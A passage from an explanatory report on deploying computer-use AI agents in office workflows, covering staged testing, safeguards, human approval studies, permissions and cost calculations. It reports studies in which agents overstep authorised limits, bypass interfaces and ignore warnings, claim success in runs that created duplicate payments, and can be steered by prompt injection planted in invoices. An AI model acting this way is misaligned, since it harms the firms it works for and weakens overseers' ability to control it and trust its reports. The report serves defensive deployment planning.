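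The second stage is limited live use with every result checked. The agent might enter bills under €500 from 20 familiar suppliers, up to ten a day. The checking program from the isolated test can do much of this checking if it has read-only access to the live records. A firm using the 124-run test would stop at the third failure.

The firm also needs a way to undo the agent's work. *Statement 36*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, tells government agencies to plan the rollout and rollback of an AI system to limit data corruption. For posted bills, the firm needs to know who will reverse the entries and how to find every bill the agent touched. *AI Guidance Grow as you learn*, from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, likewise asks for clear limits, active monitoring and a real commitment to stop if the evidence supports stopping.

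In the third stage, people check a random sample of bills, which has to be large enough to reveal a rise in the failure rate. If the rate rises to 10%, checking ten bills a week gives a 65% chance of finding at least one bad bill in the first week and an 88% chance within two weeks. At that pace, collecting 59 results takes six weeks. The firm can also check every unusual or expensive bill, but it should leave those extra checks out of its estimate for ordinary ones.

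### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, harness, screens and work that was tested. A change in any of these requires a new test, as does a new kind of case, such as the first invoices in a foreign currency.

A newer model can be worse at a particular job. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra scored lower overall than the older GPT-5.4. It was 16 points behind in car insurance but two points ahead in support for a consulting firm. How well a harness performs can also depend on the model. In *WebPageBench*, OpenManus was the best of three harnesses for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the worst of five for GPT-5.6 Luna.

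Changes to the screen can have large effects even on simple tasks:

| What varied | Agent | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen resolution, single controls | Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% | 37.5% |
| Screen resolution, single controls | UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 94.1% | 69.1% |
| Look and text of the apps, sending a message | Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 20% |
| Look and text of the apps, 15 simple tasks | Kimi-VL-3B | 63% | 4% |

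The first two rows come from *UI-CUBE* and the others from *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents the same tasks in apps with different colours, fonts, languages and descriptions. The *OpenApps* figures overstate the effect of an ordinary redesign, because some versions contained deliberately misleading text and because comparing the best version with the worst also captures chance differences. All four agents are more than a year old.

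D'Oro and colleagues found smaller but still substantial effects with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Changing only the data, the visual theme or the starting screen typically moved success rates by 9 to 21 percentage points.

Agents that read a page's structure have the same problem. *RealGUINoise* (2026), which tested seven agents on disturbed interfaces, reports that structured access alone did not guarantee robustness. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt three websites in six versions from different eras of the web. Agents that relied on images were vulnerable to the changes, and agents that read text became brittle after training on a single version. None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may cope better, so a firm using them should measure the effect itself by changing the window size, theme and starting page in its copy.

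Vendors can change hosted software without warning, and a test copy with fixed versions will then no longer match the live screens. Someone should compare the two regularly. Running a few test cases every day on the vendor's current version would catch many changes early.

For the new test, the firm should rerun the old cases, which allow a direct comparison, and add fresh ones. If six old cases switch from success to failure and none switch the other way, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided only about 3% of the time. The fresh cases guard against an agent that has only become good at the old ones. D'Oro and colleagues showed this risk with a small script that replayed a model's recorded clicks without looking at the screen. The script scored 71.1% on the original OSWorld, where each task always starts from the same state, slightly above the 70.6% of the model it copied. It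 scored 6.9% when the data and screens varied.

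## Safeguards that make an imperfect agent usable

An agent that gets one bill in eight wrong can still save work if something catches the errors before anyone pays the bills. Some safeguards make mistakes rarer, while others stop them from spreading or make them easier to reverse.

### Short pieces with a check between them

Splitting a workflow into pieces improves reliability only if each piece is checked, and repeated if it failed, before the next begins. An agent that passes each of 20 checkpoints independently 95% of the time completes 36% of its workflows, and splitting the work into four pieces of five checkpoints doesn't change that. Repeating each failed piece once raises the chance of getting a piece right from 77% to 95%, and the chance of completing all four to 81%.

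That figure is optimistic, because agents often fail the same case every time. Even when the repeat fails, the check helps because the agent stops instead of building on a wrong record. In the Arcturus Digital workflow, a check would have shown that the new customer record was for a person instead of a company before the agent attached two invoices and a payment to it.

A program can also carry facts between the pieces so that the agent doesn't have to remember them. If the first piece returns Halden's 45 days as a named value, the program can write it into the next piece's instruction. But someone has to define the pieces and write the checks, which is worthwhile only if the workflow runs much the same way each time. The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. Cristescu and colleagues found agents far better at single controls than at complex tasks, but they didn't test the same workflow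 both whole and in pieces.

### An API for the steps that have one

An agent could read Halden's PDF and customer record on the screen, and an ordinary program could then create the bill through the accounting system's API. This prevents missed clicks and unsaved drafts when creating the bill, the most important step, though the agent can still pick the wrong supplier or payment terms. The firm also has to maintain the connection and restrict what its API account can do.

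### Demonstrations

A demonstration shows an agent the route through the software that a trained employee already knows. The main evidence that this helps comes from *SCUBA*, Salesforce's test of agents on its own customer-records platform. Dai and colleagues interviewed administrators, salespeople and service staff, wrote 60 task templates and made five versions of each. In one task, the agent must create a queue for support cases, set its e-mail address and add the right group of staff. Agents work in a real Salesforce test account for at most 50 steps, and a program checks the result.

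People carried out the tasks first, and GPT-5 condensed their recorded clicks into short plans. Agents received two plans for each template. One of the plans matched the task exactly in some cases, but otherwise both were for similar tasks.

| Agent | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| *Reads the page's structure and a screenshot* | | |
| GPT-5 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| o3 | 45.7% | 50.0% |
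| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.7% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 46.2% |
| *Works from screenshots alone* | | |
| Agent-S2.5 with GPT-5 | 39.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.0% | 47.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 16.0% | 28.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (open model) | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| OpenCUA-7B (open model) | 0.7% | 5.4% |

According to the paper's summary, agents completed up to 39% of tasks without demonstrations and 50% with them, and with demonstrations they took 13% less time and cost 16% less. The open models completed under 5% without demonstrations. The 39% is the best result from screenshots alone. GPT-5 completed 51.3% without demonstrations when it could also read the page's structure, but only after the team had reworked the software that extracts that structure. The standard version missed some buttons, which made many tasks impossible.

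The savings are also less uniform than they appear in the summary. The 13% and 16% closely match what OpenAI's computer-use model saved on tasks with an exact demonstration. Over all tasks, Claude Sonnet 4, working from screenshots, took 7.3 minutes per task instead of 8.0 and cost $1.34 instead of $1.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro became slower and more expensive.

The percentages with demonstrations mostly match whole numbers of tasks out of 260, not 300, so the two columns apparently cover slightly different sets of tasks. On the tasks they share, the screenshot version of Claude Sonnet 4 still improved substantially, from about 31% to 48%. Similar demonstrations helped it almost as much as exact ones. Its success rate rose from 30% to 48% with exact demonstrations and from about a third to 47% with similar ones, so a firm probably doesn't need to record every variant of a workflow.

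Demonstrations mostly help an agent plan its route, but they can also teach it a poor one. In one task, an agent without a demonstration clicked the "Reports" tab directly. With a demonstration, it copied a person's longer route through the app search.

All of the *SCUBA* authors work for Salesforce, which benefits if customers hand over more work on its platform to AI. Salesforce's *Meet SCUBA* promises "fewer manual clicks" and more efficient sales and service teams. The finding that demonstrations help serves that interest, though the low scores without them do not. The models tested all date from 2025, and no *SCUBA* results are known for 2026 models. Newer models may need less help with Salesforce's menus, as GPT-5's small gain suggests. They will still need a firm's own rules, and hint sheets on AutomationBench, a 2026 test, produced much larger gains than demonstrations did on *SCUBA*.

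### Reading each record back

*SCUBA* also gives one example of why an agent should check each action. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to add an item to a list but clicked the word "Add" instead of the arrow beside it, and nothing happened on the screen. Because its history listed the click, the agent treated the item as added and moved on. Agent-S2.5 also missed the arrow, but it reviews its previous action at every step. It saw that the list was still empty, clicked again and completed the task.

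After the agent saves a record, the agent or a program should reopen it and compare each field with the invoice and the instruction. Comparing it with the agent's own notes would miss any error in them. The check takes a few extra steps per record. It catches wrong dates and unposted drafts, but not cases where the agent misunderstood a rule, because the record will then match what the agent intended.

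### Why a retry can pay twice

Suppose the agent clicks "Post" on the Halden bill and the page times out. The request may never have arrived, the system may have posted the bill and failed to confirm it, or the request may still be on its way. The screen looks the same in all three cases. If the agent posts the bill again, the firm may end up with two bills and pay both.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures how often agents duplicate an action by retrying it after a fault. The test simulates six services, including billing, tickets and e-mail, and interrupts agents' actions with faults such as timeouts. The agents use software commands instead of a screen and are told to do everything exactly once. When only the confirmation was lost, six leading models nearly always looked for the record before trying again, and created duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was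 still on its way, they looked, found nothing and tried again, which created duplicates in 56% of runs.

More careful checking can't fully solve this problem. Suppose an agent that finds no record always retries within *T* of the timeout, and new records take *λ* to appear in the list. If the first request takes effect more than *T* + *λ* after the timeout, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost, so it retries and creates a duplicate. Waiting longer works only if the delay has a known limit. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

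A unique reference, which developers call an idempotency key, prevents duplicate actions. The harness attaches the same key to every attempt at an action, and the receiving system will not act on that key twice. Li compared services that accepted keys for only a few actions with versions that accepted them for every action that could create a duplicate.

| What went wrong | Duplicates with few keys | Duplicates with keys available throughout |
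|---|---|---|
| The action worked but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The action worked but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| The request took effect late | 61% | 9% |
| A batch was only half saved | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no key the first time or created a new one for the retry. Among late requests, 432 retries with the original key produced no duplicates. The harness should therefore create the key and reuse it for retries, rather than relying on the model to do so.

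An on-screen form may have no field for such a key, but the supplier's invoice number can serve the same purpose if the accounting system rejects a second bill with the same supplier and number. A tax number could serve this purpose for customer records. The system has to block duplicates, because an agent may click past a warning.

Where no such rule exists, the agent should search for an existing record before every attempt. If the outcome of a first attempt is unclear, a person should determine whether it succeeded. The search can miss a record when lists update slowly. After a lost reply, agents that searched before retrying still created duplicates in 13.4% of runs with slow lists, compared with 0.8% when lists updated immediately. Agents that could not search did better than one might expect because they usually asked a human operator.

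A firm should also turn off automatic retries in the harness for anything that creates a record or moves money. In Li's test, retries cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Firms can't rely on the agent's report to reveal the problem, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs with duplicates.

### Human approval

For payments, deletions and messages to customers, the usual safeguard is to have the agent stop and ask a person for approval. This protects the firm only if the person notices what is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do, using 80 volunteers who approved or refused an agent's requests. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies full invoice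 rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless on its own.

Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
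| Those details, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising it may have helped a little more, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests. They were unpaid and had nothing at stake, so a clerk who is responsible for the accounts may take more care, but the clerk will also see far more requests than the 12 that each participant saw.

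People do little better at reviewing finished work that looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent whose work sometimes passed the visible tests but contained a hidden defect. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their attention also seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the pattern may matter in deployment because a clerk who reviews a mostly reliable agent will nearly always have just seen correct work.

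Better displays don't necessarily help people judge an agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising Microsoft's computer-use agent Magentic-UI. In one task, comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, 12 participants found errors faster but no more accurately, and were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

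Frequent prompts also teach people to dismiss them. *Options, Not Clicks*, a 2026 study of permission prompts, reports that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had approved everything automatically.

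In the one direct comparison, permission rules that users set in advance blocked 20 percentage points less agent overreach than asking users to approve each action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. The published counts imply that about 60% of the overreach went ahead under the rules, compared with about 40% when people were asked about each action. People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about.

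A firm should therefore ask reviewers for approval rarely and show them the evidence when it does, for example by placing the invoice's supplier, amount and date beside those on the bill. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends also showing whether an action can be undone. The firm could mix in a few drafts with known errors to measure how many its reviewers catch.

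### Narrow permissions

An agent can't release a payment if its login doesn't have permission to, even if its reviewer is inattentive. The agent should therefore have its own login, with permission to draft bills and close tickets but not to change a supplier's bank details. This requires some administration, and the agent will occasionally have to pass a legitimate task to a person.

The limits matter most when a task is hard, because an agent may then go beyond what its user authorised. OpenAI tested this with difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The announcement doesn't give the number of cases, so Astra's true rate could be somewhat above zero. Breaking into computers is also very different from entering bills, so these rates may not apply to enterprise work.

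OpenAI's computer-use safety test is closer to office work, although its designers chose the tasks to provoke misbehaviour. Astra had a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5% and Sol in 22.0%. OpenAI was testing its own new product, but the figures still suggest that a firm should tighten permissions before switching to an older or cheaper model.

Limits on individual actions can't catch a case like the auditor's file, where only the combination of actions is forbidden. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data each file came from and compares the result of an action with the user's instruction. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it could also block actions, the share of violations that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

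### A second agent as checker

An AI reviewer can read every action, which no clerk has time to do. In OpenAI's computer-use safety test, automatic review reduced bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. The published differences in Yan's study imply that its AI reviewer let through about 46% of the overreach, slightly more than people who approved every action did.

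Adding agents can also make each one less careful. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers in *Aligning AI Teams*, using the same Claude model for both sides of each comparison. One job was to build a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on cost, but no program could meet both, so the agents had to choose. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams did only three points worse.

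In the sepsis task, teams less often tested the finished program, found harm or tried to fix it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

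Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on software and consulting tasks divided among many agents. They didn't test a separate checker for a single agent's work on a bill. But a firm that adds one can apply the same lesson by making the checker responsible for the whole result, including whether the bill, the supplier's terms and the ticket agree. The checker needs the written checkpoints and the power to stop the run. It also needs access to the actual records, because AI judges that read only an agent's own account tend to believe it.

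### Logs, snapshots and undo

A useful log records the old and new value of every field the agent changes, along with the number of the run that changed it. Someone who finds one bad bill can then use the run number to find all the others from the same run. The logs will contain confidential data, especially if they include screenshots, so the firm has to restrict access to them.

A snapshot of the whole system is less useful on live work, because restoring it would also erase everything other staff have entered since. Hosted software may not allow a full restore either. Dai and colleagues could fully reset a Salesforce test account only by creating a new one, so they instead saved its settings in advance, compared them after each run and reversed the changes one by one. This worked because they knew which settings each task should affect. A firm can similarly save a copy of each record just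 before the agent edits it.

Undoing an action in the records doesn't always undo its effects. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer still paid twice for a time. A firm can hold outgoing payments and e-mails until the end of the day, so that the checks run while they are still easy to cancel. This delays them somewhat, but takes less attention than approving each one.

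### How firms confine agents in practice

Firms that run agents already limit them heavily. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in live or pilot use and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Of the 20 systems in the interviews, 16 follow a workflow that people laid out in advance. Only one lets its agent explore freely, and it does so in a sealed environment where the output has to pass automatic tests.

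The teams interviewed use several of the safeguards above. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems but can only read data and write reports, and engineers make the repairs. Others let an agent make changes in a separate copy, where fixed rules check them before they reach the real system. Another team gives the agent the same access rights as its user, which is simple to set up but may allow much more than a given task needs. Every team that uses an AI judge also has people review some of the results. In two systems, the judge sends doubtful cases to experts, who also check a random sample of the rest.

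The survey covers all kinds of AI agents, not just those that work through a screen, and its data date from April to November 2025. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks, and nobody inspected the systems directly. Models have improved a great deal since, so firms may now allow longer runs. But a limit of ten steps is far below the 250 or more that agents need for an *OSWorld 2.0* workflow. Firms' trust in their current agents is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely work through a long workflow alone.

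*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers who supervise agents also plan the work with the agent and restrict it in advance, but some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Yet the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the visible tests. Approval prompts are another weak point, because most of those in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, without explaining what it will do, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

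## Deciding what to hand over: costs and questions

A firm that has tested an agent and added safeguards still has to decide whether using both is cheaper than having a person do the work. The strict completion rate isn't enough to decide this, because the answer also depends on how many failures someone catches and how much the uncaught ones cost.

### What a workflow costs with an agent

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's comparison of AI models with experienced professionals, includes a simple version of the calculation. The tasks took the professionals almost seven hours on average and cost $361 in wages. Producing the same work with GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper. But an expert had to spend $86 worth of time reviewing each result, and do the task from scratch in the 61% of cases where the model's version wasn't better than the professional's. With both costs included, GPT-5 made the work only 1.18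 times cheaper. GPT-4o, whose version was better in 12.5% of cases, made it more expensive than not using AI.

That calculation treats the reviewer as catching every bad result, and it leaves out catastrophic mistakes. An agent that writes to a firm's records needs an extra term for the errors nobody catches:

expected cost = *R* + *C* + (1 − *p*) × [*d* × *H* + (1 − *d*) × *L*]

Here *R* is the cost of running the agent once, *C* is the cost of checking the result, and *p* is the strict completion rate. The agent reports or a check catches a share *d* of the failures, and a person then redoes the work at a cost of *H*. The rest go unnoticed and cause an average loss of *L*, which includes the cost of eventually fixing them.

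The running cost should be an average over all runs, because failed runs may cost more than successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a study of agents on a single software task, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. The firm also has to spread the cost of setting up and testing the agent over the work it will do. For example, $20,000 spread over 2,000 workflows adds $10 to each.

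### An illustrative calculation

The median *OSWorld 2.0* workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, which comes to $96 at an assumed $60 an hour. Suppose an agent costs $25 to run and $15 to check, completes 44% of such workflows, and has 90% of its failures caught. Redoing a failed workflow costs the full $96. If a missed error costs $1,000, the expected cost is

$25 + $15 + 0.56 × (0.9 × $96 + 0.1 × $1,000) = $144,

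or half as much again as having a person do the work. The agent breaks even when

*p* = 1 − (*H* − *R* − *C*) / (*d* × *H* + (1 − *d*) × *L*),

which is about 0.70 here. The result depends heavily on what a missed error costs.

| Cost of a missed error | Agent's cost per workflow at 44% | Break-even completion rate | Break-even if people also err in 2% of workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $94 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
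| $1,000 | $144 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| $5,000 | $368 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The agent costs slightly less than a person in the first row and nearly four times as much in the last, although its completion rate is the same in both.

The last column allows for people's mistakes, both when they first do the work and when they redo it. At $5,000 per missed error, a 2% error rate adds $100 to the cost of having a person do the work, so the agent doesn't have to be nearly as good. The 2% is an assumption, but a firm can estimate its own rate by applying the agent's checklist to a sample of its staff's finished work.

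Few firms know what a missed error costs them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore calculates the error cost at which the decision would change. For the agent above, that cost is $136 if people's mistakes are ignored. A manager then only has to judge whether a typical missed error costs more or less than $136, which is much easier than estimating the exact cost.

The average can hide a few very expensive errors, though. In *GDPval*, experts rated the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional and called about 3% of the failures catastrophic. If 97 of every 100 missed errors cost $100 each and the other three cost $30,000 each, the average is $997, and those three are enough to move a firm from the first row of the table to the second.

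Two of the example's assumptions favor the agent. The first is the 44% completion rate, the best listed on *OSWorld 2.0*. At the 3.8% rate the best agents achieved on *SaaS-Bench*, the agent would cost $133 per workflow even if a missed error cost only $100. The second is the $15 cost of a check. Reviews in *GDPval* took 27% as long as the tasks, which would make a check cost $26 here and raise the middle break-even rate from 0.70 to 0.76.

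### What agents cost to run

Published running costs for *OSWorld 2.0* vary about fiftyfold. The last column below recalculates the example with each agent's running cost and completion rate, assuming a missed error costs $1,000.

| Agent | Running cost per workflow | Strict completion | Running cost per finished workflow | Total expected cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 | $235 |
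| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | $35.80 | 13.9% | $258 | $211 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 | $201 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 | $203 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 | $195 |
| Sai, August | $15.70 | 28.25% | $56 | $164 |
| Sai, October | $14.34 | 41.7% | $34 | $138 |

The first five rows come from the launch of *OSWorld 2.0* in June. Simular, which makes Sai, reported the Sai figures itself in *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026). The October run used a newer release of the test, and its strict score may count repeated runs, as one of the partial scores published with it does. Simular also gives costs per workflow of $23.70 for Claude Opus 5 and $26.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so $25 is a reasonable assumption for a leading model from this summer.

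All of these agents would cost more than the $96 for a person. MiniMax M3 has a low cost per finished workflow, but a firm using it would have to deal with about 21 failures for every success. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $38.80 more per workflow than Opus 4.7, and its completion rate was 2.4 percentage points higher. In this example, the extra cost would be worth paying only if a missed error cost more than about $15,000.

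The harness can change the running cost as much as the model does. *StateAct*, a harness that works mainly through code, raised Opus 4.8's strict completion from 20.6% to 26.9% at about a ninth of the cost. But it used the screen on only 28 of the 108 tasks, so a firm that can give an agent only a login shouldn't expect the same saving. Simular says that after Sai completes a task, it can replay the solution as code, so the hundredth invoice costs less than the first. That would matter a great deal for routine work, but Simular gives no figure for the saving.

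The cheapest agent with a high partial score is Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026), a small model that scored 65.2% at $1.46 per workflow. Yutori published no strict score with that figure. Other agents with partial scores between 62% and 65% completed 27% to 33% of the workflows, so n2's completion rate may be in that range.

Lower agent prices will have a limited effect on the total cost. Even if the agent in the example were free to run, each workflow would still cost $119, because most of the expense comes from checking the agent's work and dealing with its failures.

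### Seven questions to ask before deploying

*What is the strict completion rate on our own cases?* A good answer is a rate for one type of workflow, measured on a random sample of the firm's work with the same model and harness the firm will use. The lower end of the confidence interval should be above the break-even rate. If break-even is 70%, completing 75 cases out of 100 isn't enough, since the true rate could be as low as 66%. Completing 80 is just enough, because the interval then starts at 71%.

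*How often does the agent repeat the result?* The tester should be able to list the cases the agent completed in every run. To route work, the firm also needs a rule that a program can use to recognise such cases before a run starts, such as "invoices in euros from suppliers already on file".

*How does it fail, and who notices?* The answer should separate visible failures from silent ones and identify who or what would discover each kind, and how soon. A failure that damages existing records is worse than one that leaves work undone. In the purchase-order workflow from *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Someone checking only for missing purchases could overlook the lost row.

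*What can it change, and can the firm undo it?* A good answer lists every kind of record the agent's login can alter, with a tested way to reverse each change. The list needs to be complete because agents don't always take the intended route. XLANG Lab reviewed 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that they bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. One agent kept shutting down LibreOffice and ignored the program's warnings about recovering documents.

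The agent may also follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands in a web page or image even when they conflict with the user's. Planting such commands is called prompt injection, and an invoice from an outside supplier is an obvious place to put them. Anthropic scans screenshots for these commands and has trained Claude to resist them, but still advises keeping the agent away from sensitive data and logins. Enterprise work nearly always requires a login, so a firm can't follow that advice completely, but it can follow OpenAI's advice for deployed services, which includes separate authentication for each session, isolated machines and limits on which sites the agent can reach.

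*Who checks, and how well?* The firm should know how long a check takes and what share of planted errors the checker finds. In the example, an agent that completes 70% of workflows breaks even if checks catch 90% of its failures, but its cost rises from $96 to $204 if they catch only half.

A checker who trusts the agent too much will work faster and catch fewer errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was led to underestimate the drafts' error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when its estimate was accurate. The experiment involved no people, but it gives a firm a reason to tell its reviewers the measured failure rate instead of the vendor's headline score.

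Checking isn't always worth its cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for a single field in a document. If the field is right with probability *q*, a review costs *c*, and an error remains after review with probability *r*, review pays when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. The rule leaves out the cost of redoing work. Adding that, and assuming that the agent reports none of its own failures, a check pays when the failure rate is above

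*C* / (*d* × (*L* − *H*)).

In the example with a $1,000 error, this is 1.8%. To be 95% confident that it can drop the checks, the firm would need 161 different cases in a row without a failure. With a $5,000 error, it would need about 880. With a $100 error, checking is never worth the cost, because catching the error saves only $4 compared with leaving it. The agent would then cost $81 per workflow without checks and $94 with them.

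*Who answers for a wrong entry?* A good answer names a manager who is responsible for the result and can stop the agent, and identifies the contract clause that covers losses. The vendors' guidance makes the customer responsible for operating and supervising the agent. With Anthropic's computer-use tool, the customer runs the harness on a machine it controls, and according to OpenAI's guide, the customer's application owns the session. The accounting system will therefore record a wrong bill as entered under the firm's own login.

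OpenAI also advises keeping a person in the loop for high-impact actions, and Anthropic suggests that a person confirm decisions with meaningful real-world consequences. Anthropic warns that Claude can request several actions at once, so the harness has to ask for confirmation before each consequential action. If it asks only at the end of the batch, the agent may already have posted a bill. A firm that builds computer use into a product for its own customers should also tell them about the risks and get their consent first.

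The contract determines who pays for a loss, so the firm should find out whether the vendor accepts any liability for an agent's actions and what limits apply. Suppose a firm pays $25 each for 2,000 workflows a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at the year's fees of $50,000. If the agent completes 44% of the workflows and checks catch 90% of the 1,120 failures, 112 errors would be missed. At $5,000 each, they would cost $560,000, and the firm would bear at least $510,000 of that even if the vendor accepted fault for every error.

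*What happens when the model or the software changes?* The firm should control when it moves to a new model, have a test ready to run before the move, and be able to return to the old version or to manual work. The August 2026 version of Anthropic's tool rejects several settings that earlier versions used, such as screen width and height, so an unmodified harness stops with an error. A change in the model's judgement is harder to notice because it produces no such error.

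Closely related models can behave very differently. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, had agents buy data from simulated sellers, some of which asked for a second payment for something the agent already had. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A firm that switched from Opus to Sonnet to save money might see no difference in ordinary purchases, since both models completed every task that tested whether they could keep to a budget.

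### Three workflows, three decisions

The questions lead to different decisions for three common kinds of office work.

| | Drafting a report from several systems | Updating customer records | Paying suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can change | Only its own draft | Records that many people use | Money that leaves the firm |
| Who would notice an error | A reviewer who compares the figures with their sources | Perhaps nobody until a letter or invoice goes wrong | An underpaid supplier, but perhaps not one paid twice |
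| Whether the firm can undo it | Yes, until someone relies on the report | Usually, if it kept the old values | Only if the recipient returns the money |
| Most useful check | A person, with a link to the source of each figure | A program that compares every changed field with the request | A block on duplicate bills, and a person who releases payments |
| Decision | Hand over the draft | Hand over the types of update that pass the test | Let the agent prepare bills, but not pay them |

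To draft a report, an agent needs only permission to read the source systems, and a reviewer can correct wrong figures without starting again. Suppose the report takes a person $96 worth of time, while the agent costs $25, a thorough review costs $26 and correcting a faulty draft costs $30. If 44% of drafts are fully correct, reviewers catch 90% of the faulty ones and each faulty draft they miss costs $100, the expected cost is about $72. Handing over the draft can save money even at a much lower completion rate. The best agent on MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets listed on Snorkel's site, passes only 15.8% of tasks. At that rate the report would still cost about $82, though weaker drafts would probably need more correcting.

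A wrong figure in a report for the board, however, could easily cost $1,000, which raises the expected cost to $122. Requiring a link to the source of every figure could reduce that. If the links helped the reviewer catch 98% of faulty drafts instead of 90%, the expected cost would fall to $79 with the same agent.

The saving disappears if nobody reviews the work properly. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares it with the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors for someone else to find.

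OpenAI lists **updating customer records** among the tedious jobs that GPT-6 Astra can do. Each update is short, and most mistakes are easy to fix once found, but they are hard to notice. Simular describes a vaccine-booking task in which GPT-5.6 Sol typed a patient's name as "Jennifer" four times, although the patient's documents spelled it "Jeniffer". The booking site accepted the wrong name. A customer system would probably accept it too, and the next search for that customer might fail.

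In the invented test described earlier, the agent completed 57 of 60 customer-record cases at $2.00 per attempt, with two visible failures and one silent one. If a person takes six minutes per update, at a cost of $6, and a silent failure costs $100, the agent's expected cost is about $3.90 per update. But the true rate of silent failures could be as high as 9%, which would raise that cost to about $11. The agent is cheaper than the person only if the rate stays below 3.8%, and the firm would need 78 cases without a silent failure to show that.

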